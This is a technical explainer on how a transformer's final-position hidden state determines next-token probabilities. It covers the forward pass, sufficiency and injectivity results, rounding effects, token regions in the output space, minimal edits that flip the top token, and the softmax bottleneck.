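# How the representation at the final input position determines a transformer's next token, and how editing it changes the output

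## How a transformer turns a text into a next-token prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama do this with a neural network, which is a long chain of matrix multiplications and simple non-linear functions with billions of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The standard network design is the transformer, which dates from 2017. A transformer keeps one vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers, for each piece of its input text, and it predicts the next piece from the vector for the last piece.

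Researchers can decode the vector at the final input position into words. They can also replace it with the vector from a different text, or add something to it, and see how the output changes. To follow these experiments, one first needs to understand the forward pass, which is the model's ordinary run from input to prediction. The prompt "The capital of France is" is enough to illustrate it.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

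Before the network processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Common English words are mostly single tokens, usually with the preceding space attached, so the prompt typically gives five: "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is". Other languages often need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The last token of the prompt, " is", occupies position 5. This is the final input position, from which the model predicts the next token.

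The model then looks up each token number in the embedding matrix, a learned table whose rows are the embeddings of the vocabulary tokens. At this stage, " France" has the same vector in every text and at every position. Older models add a second learned vector to encode the position. Most current models instead encode it later, inside the attention step, using a method called rotary embedding (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

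The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position. Each layer computes an output from the stream's current contents and adds it to the stream. We can picture the forward pass as a grid, with a column for each position and a row for each stage of processing. We write h(i, ℓ) for the vector at position i after layer ℓ, and h(i, 0) for the embedding. If the model has L layers, the column above " is" runs from h(5, 0) to h(5, L). Any vector in that column is a final-position state, and the top one, h(5, L), is the final hidden state.

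The grid is large even for a short prompt. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Five tokens therefore produce 165 vectors (five embeddings, then five more after each layer), or about 676,000 numbers. Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers.

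### What one layer does

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), often called the feedforward network. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP processes information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

Both parts work on a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps its original numbers. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean from each of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 and other current models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead. Both methods remove the vector's overall size,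 so doubling every number in it leaves the normalised result the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations include to avoid dividing by zero.

An attention layer contains a number of heads that run side by side, eight of them in the original transformer and 128 in Llama 3.1 405B. Each head has its own learned matrices. At every position the head multiplies the normalised state by three of these matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that is gathering information. Keys and values are what a position offers to others: the key determines how strongly a query matches it, and the value is the content that the head passes on. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the head computes

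score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where the dot is the ordinary dot product and d is the length of the query and key vectors. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head's result is the weighted sum of the values. A last matrix brings this back to the width of the stream, and the layer adds the results from all heads to the stream at position i.

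Suppose that one head at " is" puts a weight of 0.7 on " France" and 0.3 on " capital". Its result is 0.7 v(4) + 0.3 v(2), and the vector at " is" now contains information from two other columns. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) stress that attention is the only component that takes input from other tokens' streams. Without attention, the column above " is" would be the same for any text of the same length ending in that word.

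In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax wherever the key position j is greater than the query position i. The softmax then turns those scores into weights of exactly zero. With five tokens, the mask leaves 15 of the 25 query-key pairs. The position of "The" can attend only to itself, the position of " France" cannot attend to " is", and only the position of " is" can attend to the whole prompt.

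The MLP follows attention. A first matrix expands the normalised state into a wider vector (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer), a non-linear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix returns the result to the original width. One common choice of function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer has its own MLP weights, which it uses at every position. Ferrando and colleagues also describe a popular interpretation of the MLP as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the state and the second holds the vectors to add when a pattern is present. The MLP at " is" takes no input from the column above " France", so it can work on information about France only after attention has brought that information over.

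Two lines sum up the layer, with m for the state between the two parts and the normalisation left inside each part:

m(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + Attention(h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1))

h(i, ℓ) = m(i, ℓ) + MLP(m(i, ℓ))

Since every step is an addition, the final hidden state of a 32-layer model is a sum of 65 vectors: one embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the next token in the highest layers. For example, the stream at " is" begins as a vector for the word "is" and ends as a vector that the model can use to compute a high score for " Paris".

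### From the final hidden state to a token

The output step starts with one more normalisation. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row's dot product with the normalised final hidden state is that token's logit, its raw score. For Llama 3.1 405B, with about 128,000 vocabulary tokens, U holds some two billion numbers. Many models save space by using a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, a practice known as weight tying. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. The whole step, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) presents in equivalent notation, fits on one line:

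p = softmax(U · norm(h(n, L)))

Here n is the final input position, 5 in the example, and p is a list with one probability for each vocabulary token.

If the vocabulary contained only " Paris", " the", " a" and " located", with logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, the softmax would turn these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, keeping the tokens in the same order (the logits come from Jurafsky and Martin, who use them for a different prompt). Adding the same amount to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Hugging Face's *Next token prediction with GPT* reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives " three" a probability of 39.71% after "One, two,".

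The network outputs probabilities, and a separate rule uses them to pick the token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit, so it picks " Paris" every time. This makes prose repetitive, so chat systems more often sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Plain sampling occasionally produces an odd word, because a real vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens and their probabilities add up.

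Several rules adjust the probabilities before a token is sampled. Temperature sampling divides all logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises " Paris" from 0.44 to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27, close to an even split. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen threshold, so it keeps fewer tokens when one dominates and more when many are plausible. None of these rules changes the forward pass that produces the logits.

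### Generating a longer text

One forward pass gives one new token. To write a sentence, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again. If the choice was " Paris", the input now has six tokens and the final input position moves from " is" to " Paris". The new column starts from the embedding of " Paris", passes through every layer, and ends in a prediction for the seventh token, perhaps a full stop. The software repeats this until the model produces a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a set length.

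The first five columns do not change when the sixth is added, because the causal mask prevents them from using information from it. Their keys and values also stay the same, so the software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, and computes only the new column at each further step. Each head compares that column's query with six keys. Without the cache, it would compute all 21 permitted scores.

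The next column receives the embedding of the chosen token and the keys and values that each layer computed and stored at " is". It does not receive the final hidden state at " is" directly, because no attention layer comes after that state to compute keys and values from it.

Training uses the same forward pass but takes a prediction from every column. Given the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model predicts the second token from the column above "The", the third from the column above " capital", and so on, for five predictions in a single pass. At each position the training program measures the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.44 for " Paris" means a loss of 0.82. The program averages the losses and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average. Each column receives the true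 token as input, even if the previous column's prediction was wrong. Training needs the causal mask because without it the column above " is" could copy " Paris" from the next column instead of predicting it.

A trained model produces a distribution over the next token at every position of a prompt, including one for what might follow "The capital of". *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) treats the output as a table with one distribution per position, the last of which is for the unknown next word. Generating text requires only that last distribution, so the software can skip the output step at earlier positions. It still has to process those positions to compute their keys and values.

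Later training teaches a model to follow instructions and to prefer some kinds of reply over others. This changes the parameters but not the sequence of steps, so a chatbot runs the same loop. Its input is one long sequence containing the developer's instructions and the user's message, and the token at the final input position is often a formatting marker that opens the assistant's turn.

Each state in the grid is identified by its position and layer, and an experimenter with access to the model's internals can read, replace or steer it. Reading a state means computing something from it without changing the run, such as decoding it into vocabulary words with a method called a lens. Replacing a state means overwriting it with the state from another run, such as one on "The capital of Italy is", and letting the rest of the forward pass continue from there. Steering a state means adding a chosen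 vector to it to move the output in a particular direction.

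## Why the final hidden state is sufficient for the prediction

In a standard transformer, the final hidden state contains everything about the prompt that can affect the next-token distribution, because the output step computes the distribution from that state alone. At earlier layers, the state at the final position may be incomplete, because later attention steps can still bring in information from other positions.

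### The deduction

The output step computes p = softmax(U · norm(h)), where h is short for h(n, L). The unembedding matrix U and the normalisation's gain and offset are fixed after training, so h is the only input that varies. The normalisation, matrix multiplication and softmax are all deterministic, so two prompts that produce the same h get the same logits and the same probability for every token in the vocabulary. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that earlier positions affect the next token only by shaping the last position's state.

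However, different states can give the same distribution. For example, doubling h barely changes the result of normalisation. Far more states give the same most probable token but differ in the other probabilities. The next section describes the regions these states form.

The final hidden state determines a probability distribution over next tokens rather than a single token. In the toy example, " Paris" has a probability of 0.44, so plain sampling returns a different token in 56% of runs.

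The deduction also applies only to the next token. The computation at the following position uses stored keys and values, none of which were computed from h(n, L). Two prompts could in principle have the same final hidden state and produce the same first token, but then produce different later tokens because their stored keys and values differ.

In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, Wang, Ma and Xu (2026) correctly write the distribution for one token as a softmax of the hidden state times the output matrix. They then assume that a fixed hidden state determines the whole decoded text, which does not follow. Their method for making a model reason step by step does not depend on this stronger claim, because it checks the hidden state at every new token and adjusts it where necessary.

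### What the state settles at earlier layers

Suppose the forward pass has finished layer ℓ, somewhere below the top. Attention in layer ℓ+1 makes the next final-position state depend on the states at all n positions, and the same happens at every later layer. The prediction is therefore a function of the whole row of the grid:

p = F_ℓ(h(1, ℓ), …, h(n, ℓ))

Here F_ℓ is all the layers above ℓ plus the output step. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this layer by layer in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* and call it the residual Markov property. Given the row, how the model arrived at it does not affect the prediction.

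In a model with rotary embedding, the final-position state at the bottom of the grid, h(5, 0), is the embedding of " is" for both "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". At this layer, everything that distinguishes the two prompts is in another column. By the top of the grid, whatever the model uses to predict " Paris" or " Rome" must be in the last column. The architecture does not determine at which layer this information moves there, so researchers have to find that by experiment.

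The final-position state becomes sufficient on its own after the last layer's attention, which is the last operation that brings in information from other positions. The MLP that follows works within a single position, so the intermediate state m(n, L) is already sufficient. The state one layer down, h(n, L−1), is not sufficient alone because one more attention step follows it.

Because of the causal mask, overwriting h(n, ℓ) does not change the earlier columns. If an experimenter copies a final-position state from the prompt about Italy into the prompt about France, the remaining layers combine it with keys and values from the France prompt. The same vector can therefore lead to different predictions in different prompts, unless the experimenter inserts it after the last attention step.

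### Testing the argument on running models

Qasim and colleagues checked these consequences on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In one test, each model greedily decoded 30 tokens in response to "Explain why the sky is blue in simple terms", once with the KV cache and once by reprocessing the entire sequence for each new token. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, and the runs without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. This is what we should expect if the cache only saves time and holds nothing the model cannot recompute from the states.

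The researchers also recomputed individual keys and values from the residual stream and compared them with the cached ones. In the five models whose layers all attend to the full context, the two sets were bit-for-bit identical. The sixth model, Gemma 3 4B, has 29 layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. In those layers, the values matched but the keys did not, because the recomputation used each token's position in the whole text instead of its position in the window. The mismatch comes from the recomputation procedure, and a sliding-window layer still computes its output from the hidden states and their positions.

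In a second experiment, the team replaced the residual stream itself. The donor prompt was "What is the capital of Australia?" and the recipient prompt was "What language is spoken in France?" At each of the 30 layers of a small model, SmolLM2-135M, the team replaced the recipient's states with the donor's and let the forward pass continue. The model answered "Canberra" every time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched and donor distributions was exactly zero at every layer, which means the distributions were identical. The same was true at all 24 layers of a second model.

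This result confirms the row-by-row version of the claim, but it doesn't isolate the final position, because the team replaced the whole stream. The remaining layers then carried out the donor's computation, so any result other than zero would have indicated a bug or a hidden route for information. Testing whether the final position alone held "Canberra" at a given layer would require replacing only that state.

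### Rounding

The deduction treats states as exact numbers, but hardware stores them with limited precision. Models usually run in a 16-bit format, FP16 or BF16, and more rarely in the more precise 32-bit format FP32. Because of rounding, the result of a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, so two mathematically equivalent programs can produce slightly different states.

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) reports much less consistent results for cached and uncached generation. In FP16, all 31,500 pairs of runs across three models diverged within 128 tokens. In a smaller FP32 test, no token changed. The FP32 result suggests that rounding can flip tokens, but the 100% divergence in FP16 is hard to attribute to rounding alone. The paper reports a relative rounding error of about 0.036%, yet cached and uncached states in Mistral 7B pointed in almost unrelated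 directions after the first layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.015. The flip rate in the FP16 baseline for the FP32 test was also only about 1%. The cached and uncached programs may also have differed in some other way.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 and found that 49% to 100% of greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and the task. Rounding changes the chosen token when it raises another token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. The small model TinyLlama gave different outputs on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. At the first token where the outputs differed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 in matched cases where the outputs agreed. After that token, the two runs have different inputs, and their outputs often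 diverge further.

Du and colleagues also state that, on hardware, the same final hidden state gives bit-identical logits if the output step runs in FP32 with a deterministic program, whichever format the earlier layers used. When they recomputed the output step this way only at near-ties, the number of identical TinyLlama outputs rose from 41 to 63 out of 100. Many of the remaining differences came from hidden states that had already diverged before the output step.

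In a related effect, models used over the internet can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In a paper quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines attributes this mainly to server load, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together. In all these cases, rounding alters the state or the arithmetic that the output step applies to it, but does not give earlier tokens a separate route to the output.

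### Different prompts give different states

The sufficiency argument covers the step from the final hidden state to the prediction. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the preceding step, from the prompt to that state, is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts have different final hidden states.

The theorem applies to transformers with a causal mask, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes the function around each point, as is true of the exponential function. The MLP activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not real-analytic because it has a corner at zero, but Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 modern models and found that all of them use functions that are. The starting parameters must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.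 Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1.

The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for every choice of parameters or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A single choice of parameters that gives the prompts different final hidden states rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, the embeddings can create this difference. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can carry the differing token's information to the last position. Randomly drawn parameters therefore give the two prompts the same final hidden state with probability zero.

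The probability of a collision stays zero after any finite number of training steps. Each gradient step is also a real-analytic map, which can stretch and bend regions of the parameter space but cannot flatten a region with volume into one without volume. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

The guarantee has limits. A person can build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof covers plain and mini-batch gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with more complex methods such as AdamW. It also assumes exact real numbers, but a computer could round two very close states to the same value.

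Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in trained models, where different prompts produce the same last-position state. They collected 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, code and other text, and compared the states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They found no collisions at any layer they examined. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair of final hidden states was 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every possible vocabulary token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, and again they found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the internal states to 8 bits.

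The final hidden state evidently holds more than the identity of the next token. In one of the tests, the researchers ended 10,000 different Wikipedia passages with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". Both models predicted "dog" every time, but the final hidden states were all distinct, with a minimum distance between them of 6.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 in Mistral 7B.

That extra information may be hard to extract, and the model may not use it. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed prompts from the states at all positions of one layer. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered every token of 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

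Injectivity also means that the final hidden state in an unedited run identifies the prompt, which determines the probabilities of all possible replies. Editing the state breaks this indirect connection to the whole reply. Changing h(n, L) changes the next-token distribution but not the stored keys and values, so the edit can affect the rest of the reply only through the token that the decoding rule picks.

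### An additive stream does not make the network linear

John Hewitt explains in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that adding a vector v to the state after layer q changes the input to every later layer, and therefore its output. The final hidden state is a sum of layer outputs, so it contains v plus all of those changes, and no simple rule predicts the changes from v.

Doubling an edit to the stream can more than double its effect. Suppose the stream is a single number, and the next layer adds the amount by which it exceeds 2, or zero if it does not. A stream of 1 stays at 1. If we first add 1, the stream becomes 2 and the layer adds nothing, so the result rises by 1. If we first add 2, the stream becomes 3 and the layer adds another 1, so the result rises by 3, which is three times as much. In a real transformer, the MLPs and normalisation cause most of this nonlinearity, and attention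 contributes as well.

Hewitt notes that even a network without residual connections is "linear" in the trivial sense that its last state is a weighted sum of layer outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last and 0 on the rest. What does hold is that the prediction is log-linear in the last layer. For two tokens a and b with rows u(a) and u(b) in the unembedding matrix,

log(p(a) / p(b)) = (u(a) − u(b)) · norm(h)

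so a change in the normalised final hidden state has an exactly proportional effect on the log of the ratio. No such formula is available further down, where researchers apply lenses and steering vectors. Hewitt accepts that such methods often work to some extent, perhaps because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions on which they work. His point is that their support has to come from experiments, since the architecture does not guarantee it.

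### Designs that change the claim

Everything so far assumes one residual stream per token and an output step that uses only the last position's state. In some recent models, one of these assumptions doesn't hold.

Hyper-connections give each token several residual streams. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, has four streams of 4,096 numbers each, so the state at one position is a table X with four rows and 16,384 numbers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, describe how each attention or feedforward step updates the table. In slightly simplified notation,

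X_new = M · X + w · F(r · X)

The four weights in r combine the rows into one input vector for the attention or feedforward computation F. The four weights in w distribute the result across the rows, and the 4 × 4 matrix M mixes the old rows with each other. Apart from the attention inside F, these operations work within one token position. If the output step also uses only the last position, the sufficiency argument still holds, but it applies to the whole table at that position instead of the single vector h.

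An experimenter who wants to transplant the final-position state in such a model has to move all four rows of the table, because one is not enough. Zhao and colleagues found that the streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash carry distinct content, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 after the first layer. When they let each step use only the two streams with the largest weights, for either its input or its output, the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by 12% to 14%. With three streams, it rose by at most 2.7%. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model of this type, with 781 million parameters. They set two of its four streams to zero and then restored one of them. Depending on the pair, this undid between 58% and 84% of the change in the output distribution, averaged over layers.

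Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, change the output step itself. They add a second output head that can copy a token from the context, and the model mixes its distribution with the ordinary one:

p = (1 − λ) · p_LM + λ · p_copy

The ordinary distribution p_LM depends only on the final hidden state at the last position. The copy head works like one more attention step. It computes a query from that state and a key from the final hidden state at every position in the context, then turns the matches into weights. A token's probability under p_copy is the total weight on the positions where it occurs. The mixing weight λ also depends on earlier positions, because the copy head can skip copying when no key matches well.

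Suppose λ is 0.5, the ordinary head gives " Paris" a probability of 0.44, and the copy head puts a weight of 0.8 on an earlier " Paris". The mixture gives " Paris" a probability of 0.22 + 0.40 = 0.62. If we keep all the hidden states the same and change only the token recorded at that earlier position to " Rome", the probability of " Paris" falls to 0.22 and that of " Rome" rises by 0.40. The final hidden state at the last position therefore no longer determines the distribution on its own, because we also need the final hidden states at the earlier positions and the tokens in the context.

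Godey and Artzi trained such models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. At that size, the models reached the final loss of comparable standard models 1.25 to 2 times faster. With the copy head, later positions also compare their queries with a key computed from the final hidden state, which doesn't happen in a standard transformer. Editing that state can therefore influence later tokens directly, even if the next token stays the same.

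## Which final hidden states produce which token

For any final hidden state, one token has the highest logit (apart from exact ties), and greedy decoding picks that token. The unembedding matrix therefore divides the space of possible states into regions, one for each token that can have the highest logit. These regions depend only on the model's weights, so researchers can study them without running the model.

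Let z be norm(h), the normalised final hidden state, and let u(a) be token a's row in the unembedding matrix. The logit of a is u(a) · z.

### Token regions

Token a beats token b when

(u(a) − u(b)) · z > 0

The states at which a and b have equal logits form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. It passes through the origin at right angles to u(a) − u(b), and a has the higher logit on one side of it. There is one such hyperplane for every other token, or about 128,000 in Llama 3.1 405B. The states on a's side of all of them make up a's region, where a has the highest logit overall.

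The region of final hidden states where token a has the largest logit is convex. If a has the largest logit at two states, it also does at every state on the straight line between them, because its lead over each other token there is a weighted average of its positive leads at the two ends. The region is also a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its states. Doubling a state z doubles every logit and keeps their order the same, so only the direction of z determines the top token. The length of z scales the gaps between logits, and doubling it has the same effect on the probabilities as halving the temperature.

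Some models add a fixed bias b(a) to each token's logit. The regions are still convex, but the hyperplanes no longer have to pass through the origin. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) point out in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that some regions can then be bounded, so the length of z can also affect which token has the highest logit.

In a toy model with three tokens, two-dimensional states and no biases or normalisation, the unembedding rows are u(A) = (2, 0), u(B) = (0, 2) and u(C) = (1, 1). At z = (3, 1), the logits of A, B and C are 6, 2 and 4, and the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. The highest logit is A's when the first coordinate of z is larger and B's when the second is larger. C never has the highest logit alone, because its row is the midpoint of the other two and its logit is therefore always the average of theirs.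 All three tie when the coordinates are equal.

### The regions as a weighted Voronoi diagram

A Voronoi diagram divides a space among a set of centres by assigning each point to the nearest one. A Laguerre-Voronoi diagram, or power diagram, also gives each centre c a weight ν. It assigns each point z to the centre with the smallest Laguerre distance, ‖z − c‖² − ν, so a point can be assigned to a centre with a large weight even when another centre is closer.

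Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, prove that the token regions form such a diagram, with these centres and weights:

c(a) = u(a) / 2

ν(a) = b(a) + ‖u(a)‖² / 4

We can verify this by expanding the square. The terms in ‖u(a)‖² cancel, which leaves

‖z − c(a)‖² − ν(a) = ‖z‖² − (u(a) · z + b(a))

The bracket on the right is a's logit, and ‖z‖² is the same for every token, so the token with the smallest Laguerre distance has the highest logit. At z = (3, 1) in the toy model, ‖z‖² is 10 and the logits of A, B and C are 6, 2 and 4, so their Laguerre distances are 4, 8 and 6.

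Most current models have no output bias, but the diagram is still weighted because the rows differ in length. In the toy model, A and B each have a weight of 1 and C has a weight of 0.5. With equal weights, C's region would be a strip along the diagonal between A and B, but C's lower weight shrinks that strip to nothing.

The theorem restates the logit comparison exactly, so it adds no prediction about which token wins. Ma and Wolfinger also use the diagram to look for hierarchies, such as "dog" under "animal". Without biases, their score for whether token a dominates token b equals half of (u(a) − u(b)) · u(b), which is positive when a would beat b at a state pointing along b's own row. They take a positive score to show that b's region lies inside a's, but two token regions cannot overlap, and their proof covers only one point. Even so, after subtracting a baseline, they used the score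 to identify members of four categories in the model Phi-2 with 59% to 88% accuracy, compared with about 51% for random tokens. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, accuracy ranged from 45% to 92%.

### The smallest edit that changes the winner

Suppose token a beats token b by a margin of m = (u(a) − u(b)) · z, and an experimenter wants to add a vector e to z so that they tie. The edit has to satisfy

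(u(b) − u(a)) · e = m

The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it reaches that maximum only when they point in the same direction. The shortest possible e therefore points along u(b) − u(a) and has length

m / ‖u(b) − u(a)‖

This is the perpendicular distance from z to the hyperplane on which a and b tie. Moving z along that perpendicular to just past the hyperplane puts b ahead of a. Without biases, the shortest edit that makes a and b tie is never longer than z itself, because all tokens tie at the origin.

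In the toy model, A's logit exceeds B's by 4 at z = (3, 1), and u(B) − u(A) is (−2, 2), with a length of about 2.83. The shortest edit that produces a tie is therefore (−1, 1), with a length of about 1.41. It moves the state to (2, 2), where all three logits are 4. Going slightly further, to (1.9, 2.1), gives logits of 3.8, 4.2 and 4.0, so B has the highest logit. Moving the state along B's row instead takes an edit of length 2 to reach a tie, because that edit raises B's logit without lowering A's.

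Greedy decoding picks the most probable token however small its lead, but a small lead makes little difference to sampling. Just past the tie, B's probability is only slightly more than one third, so sampling still returns A or C almost two times in three. To give B the probability of 0.87 that A had at the start, the edit has to be twice as long, ending at (1, 3).

### Beating every other token

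The formula compares b with only one rival at a time, so an edit that puts b ahead of a can leave a third token ahead of both. Suppose C's row in the toy model were (1.2, 1.2) instead of (1, 1). At (2, 2), A and B would still tie at 4, but C would win with 4.8. The shortest edit that ties B with its highest-scoring rival would then be about (−1.62, 1.08), with a length of 1.94. It points along u(B) − u(C), even though A was the original winner.

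With a full vocabulary, the experimenter has to find the shortest e that satisfies

(u(b) − u(i)) · (z + e) ≥ ε for every other token i

where ε is a small positive margin. This is a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, and it has exactly one solution if b has a region. The length from the pairwise formula, calculated for each rival, gives a lower bound. If several rivals limit the edit at once, the solution combines several row differences and can be longer than any of the pairwise edits.

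Finding any state at which b wins is simpler than finding one near z. Grivas and colleagues write the problem as a linear programme with one inequality per rival token, but found this slow for vocabularies of more than about 1,000 tokens, so they try a shortcut first. It starts with b's own row as the state. Each step finds the token that currently wins and reflects the state across the hyperplane between that token and b, which moves the state twice as far as the smallest edit that would make the two tie. The search stops when b wins or after 2,500 steps. For the language models in their study, it took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average.

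### Edits made before the final normalisation

Experimenters often edit h, the state before the final normalisation. With RMSNorm, we can move the learned gain into the unembedding matrix by defining v(a) as the row u(a) with each entry multiplied by the matching gain. The logit of a is then

v(a) · h / rms(h)

Every token's logit has the same positive divisor, the root mean square of h, so the divisor does not affect which token wins. The regions in the space of h are therefore also convex cones, with v(a) in place of u(a). The shortest edit to h that makes a and b tie points along v(b) − v(a) and has length

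m · rms(h) / ‖v(b) − v(a)‖

Making an unnormalised state ten times as large leaves its logits the same, but an edit must then be ten times as long to have the same effect. An edit of fixed length can therefore change the top token in one prompt and have almost no effect in another.

Normalisation also limits the effect of very large edits. As the edit grows, h turns towards the edit's direction, and z approaches the normalised edit vector. If the toy model used RMSNorm without a gain, every z would lie √2 from the origin. No edit, however large, could then raise B's probability above 0.87, its value at z = (−1, 1).

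With LayerNorm, adding the same amount to every number in h doesn't change the logits, and the learned offset adds a fixed bias to each token's logit. The boundaries between regions can therefore be curved in the space of h, in which case the formula for the shortest edit to h is only an approximation.

### The softmax bottleneck

Choosing the top token is a much weaker requirement than matching a whole distribution. In the toy model, C's logit is the average of A's and B's, so its probability is always the geometric mean of theirs:

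p(C) = √(p(A) · p(B))

No state can give A and B probabilities of 45% each and C 10%, because whenever A and B are equally likely, all three tokens have a probability of one third.

Large models have many relations of this kind, because their vocabularies contain many more tokens than their hidden states contain numbers. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) proves that, with states of d numbers, the lists of log-probabilities therefore lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. Llama 3.1 405B has states of 16,384 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so more than 111,000 independent linear relations between its log-probabilities must hold for every prompt.

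Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They consider a matrix with a row for every context and a column for every token, where each entry is the token's true log-probability in that context. The matrix's rank is its number of linearly independent rows. If d is smaller than the rank minus 1, the model must give the wrong distribution for at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are.

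Whether this matters in practice depends on the rank of the true matrix, which nobody can observe. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the rank is high because word choice depends on context in so many ways: "north" often comes before "korea" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history. As a remedy, they proposed a mixture of softmaxes, in which the model computes several state vectors for each context, turns each into a distribution, and averages the distributions. Averaging the vectors first would not help, because the result would be another vector of d numbers. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test text, the mixture lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This fits the hypothesis, but the mixture might have helped for other reasons.

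*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the hypothesis more directly. Izzo counted which tokens followed about 84,000 contexts in the Pythia models' training data, then fitted the resulting distributions with a softmax whose logit matrix had a rank of at most 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The vectors for each context could take any value, so rank was the only constraint. The fit was much closer than that of any trained Pythia model, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. For these contexts, the bottleneck therefore explains little of the models' error. But the models made about 300 billion predictions during training, and the low-rank fit might be worse on a larger sample.

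Trained models also have more low-dimensional structure than their output layers require. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices of the logits that follow many combinations of prompts and continuations. Low-rank matrices approximated these well in a range of models, although the limit on single-token logits does not require this. The researchers also generated a reply to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

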